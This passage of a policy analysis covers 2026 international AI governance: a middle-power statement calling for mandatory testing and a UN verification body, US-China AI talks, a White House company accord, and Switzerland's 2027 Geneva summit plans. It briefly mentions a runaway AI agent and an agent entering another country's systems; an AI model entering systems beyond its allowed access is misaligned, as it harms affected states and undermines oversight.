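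- Governments should agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and spread the expertise needed for evaluation to all regions.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, verify that developers meet them and call states together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

These are the strongest requests that a group made up mainly of middle powers has made since the summits began. The leaders returned to the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on, and wanted states to meet if a threshold was crossed. They also asked for mandatory testing, whereas the New Delhi Declaration endorsed only voluntary measures by industry.

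The statement is not binding. The leaders did not set thresholds, decide who would have the right to inspect developers, or ask companies to slow down their research. Stubb said he would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea only because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the next G20 presidency, which Britain will hold, would take it up, because both groups are more focused than the UN. Both remarks appear in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting.

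Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. Kazakhstan had also helped to found China's organisation two months earlier, so governments could take part in both.

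The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not join the statement. By joining, the American and Chinese governments would have supported outside checks on their own companies. Britain's absence is harder to explain, because the leaders asked for independent evaluation and Britain has the most experienced institute for it. So far Britain has preferred to work with other middle powers through that institute rather than endorse a demand for mandatory testing.

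India, Japan and South Korea also seem not to have signed. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls Singapore the only Asian signatory. Kazakhstan and the Emirates signed too, so that is wrong if Asia includes them, but it suggests that no other government from East or South Asia had joined. The Indian newspaper Hindustan Times does not name an Indian signatory. The statement remained open, so any of the three could have signed later.

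India's absence is striking because Modi had asked for something similar in December 2023. But India later promised Washington rules that favour growth, which would have been hard to reconcile with a demand for mandatory tests. The statement would have been less of a change for South Korea, whose law already puts binding duties on AI developers.

Canada did join, with Mark Carney supporting the plan in September without American backing. In June, he had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI safety. He may want both the plan and the coalition, but a US-led coalition would probably not begin by asking for a UN institution to verify what American companies do.

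Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave one reason for a small country to sign the statement. He said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require international cooperation. Singapore had already led joint tests of publicly available models. The statement calls for the access Singapore would need to test unreleased models.

### Washington, Beijing and the American companies

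While these leaders were asking for common rules, the United States and China were arranging their own talks. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and promised further discussions on AI safety, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet four days later. Before that meeting, Stubb said guardrails would be in both countries' interest.

After talks with China, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

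Middle powers have good reason to want US-China talks to succeed. An agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all frontier developers, which no coalition of other states can do. A direct channel might also stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But Australia would not learn through that channel that an American agent had entered an Australian system. Other countries would also have no say over which risks the two powers discuss or what they keep secret.

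On 23 September Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council. The Council has legal powers, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and India has no permanent seat.

Six days later, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement, unenforceable in court, under which companies have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

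An outside auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or ignored, and a middle power would benefit if the company then fixed its model for everyone. But foreign governments are not parties to the accord, which is between the companies and the American president. Australia's proposed regulator would give one such government the right to evaluate models and penalise developers itself. American officials can also use the accord to argue that new foreign rules are unnecessary because the companies have already agreed to audits.

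### Switzerland's plan for the next summit

The summit series returns to Europe on 21 and 22 June 2027, with a summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit will take place directly before or after AI for Good, an annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. It should be easier for poorer governments to take part, because delegates can attend both events on one trip and many countries already have diplomats in Geneva.

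The two Swiss priorities are to use AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and to create the conditions for trustworthy and responsible AI. In July the Swiss described the second as the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives a version that omits "safe" but covers the development of AI as well as its use. Including development is more useful for oversight of frontier models, because developers can first find dangerous abilities at that stage. Neither version mentions testing or risk thresholds.

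The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. She will help set the agenda, bring in senior participants and suggest results. Many governments have jointly funded CERN's research for decades, so she has experience of the kind of lasting cooperation that the summits lack. But CERN's members share one laboratory, whereas most governments at the summits have no control over the AI models they discuss.

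Sponsors may help pay for the event, but the Swiss government says their money will not influence its strategy, official agenda or political results, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* also reports. The rule is sensible because AI companies may be both sponsors and a subject of the talks, though sponsors can still benefit from meeting ministers.

Switzerland's most original aim is to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) calls this a key priority for Swiss officials. The officials have not said in these announcements whether this means a permanent secretariat, a fixed way of choosing hosts or a regular link with the UN.

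### How Geneva compares with the reform proposals

A small permanent office would fill one of the gaps that Velasco and colleagues identified in the summit series. It could check whether companies publish the usage figures they promised in New Delhi, maintain the Trusted AI Commons, and take up the neglected work on risk thresholds.

Velasco and colleagues also proposed separating the talks on advanced AI from the wider discussion of its benefits. The plan for Geneva combines the two. The Swiss want governments, companies, scientists, international organisations and civil society to attend the same event, which they hope will produce partnerships and joint initiatives. This aim is close to Leicht's view of summits as places to exchange information and make deals. Such partnerships suit the access agenda because work to train officials or share computing can begin without agreement among 90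 governments.

A summit attended by thousands of people is a poor setting for negotiations on dangerous models. Companies will not discuss a serious weakness in an unreleased system there, and governments will not share secret test results. A smaller meeting would be more useful, and it would matter which countries were invited. Switzerland, like India, was absent from the testing session at Bletchley, which may make it more willing to include other middle powers.

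Chatham House's researchers are probably right that a better-designed summit will not persuade the great powers to accept inspections, but some useful reforms do not require inspections. Governments could agree in Geneva on how soon a developer should tell a country that an agent has entered its systems, and on which office should receive the report. The Australian case is a practical example, and two of the largest American developers have said they would welcome such a reporting duty there.

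According to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), the UN Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. The Geneva summit follows a month later. Governments could use the UN meeting to discuss the new institution that Stubb and Støre want, then draft the reporting rule in Geneva with the companies present. The Geneva summit is not a UN body, so the United States may find it easier to accept.
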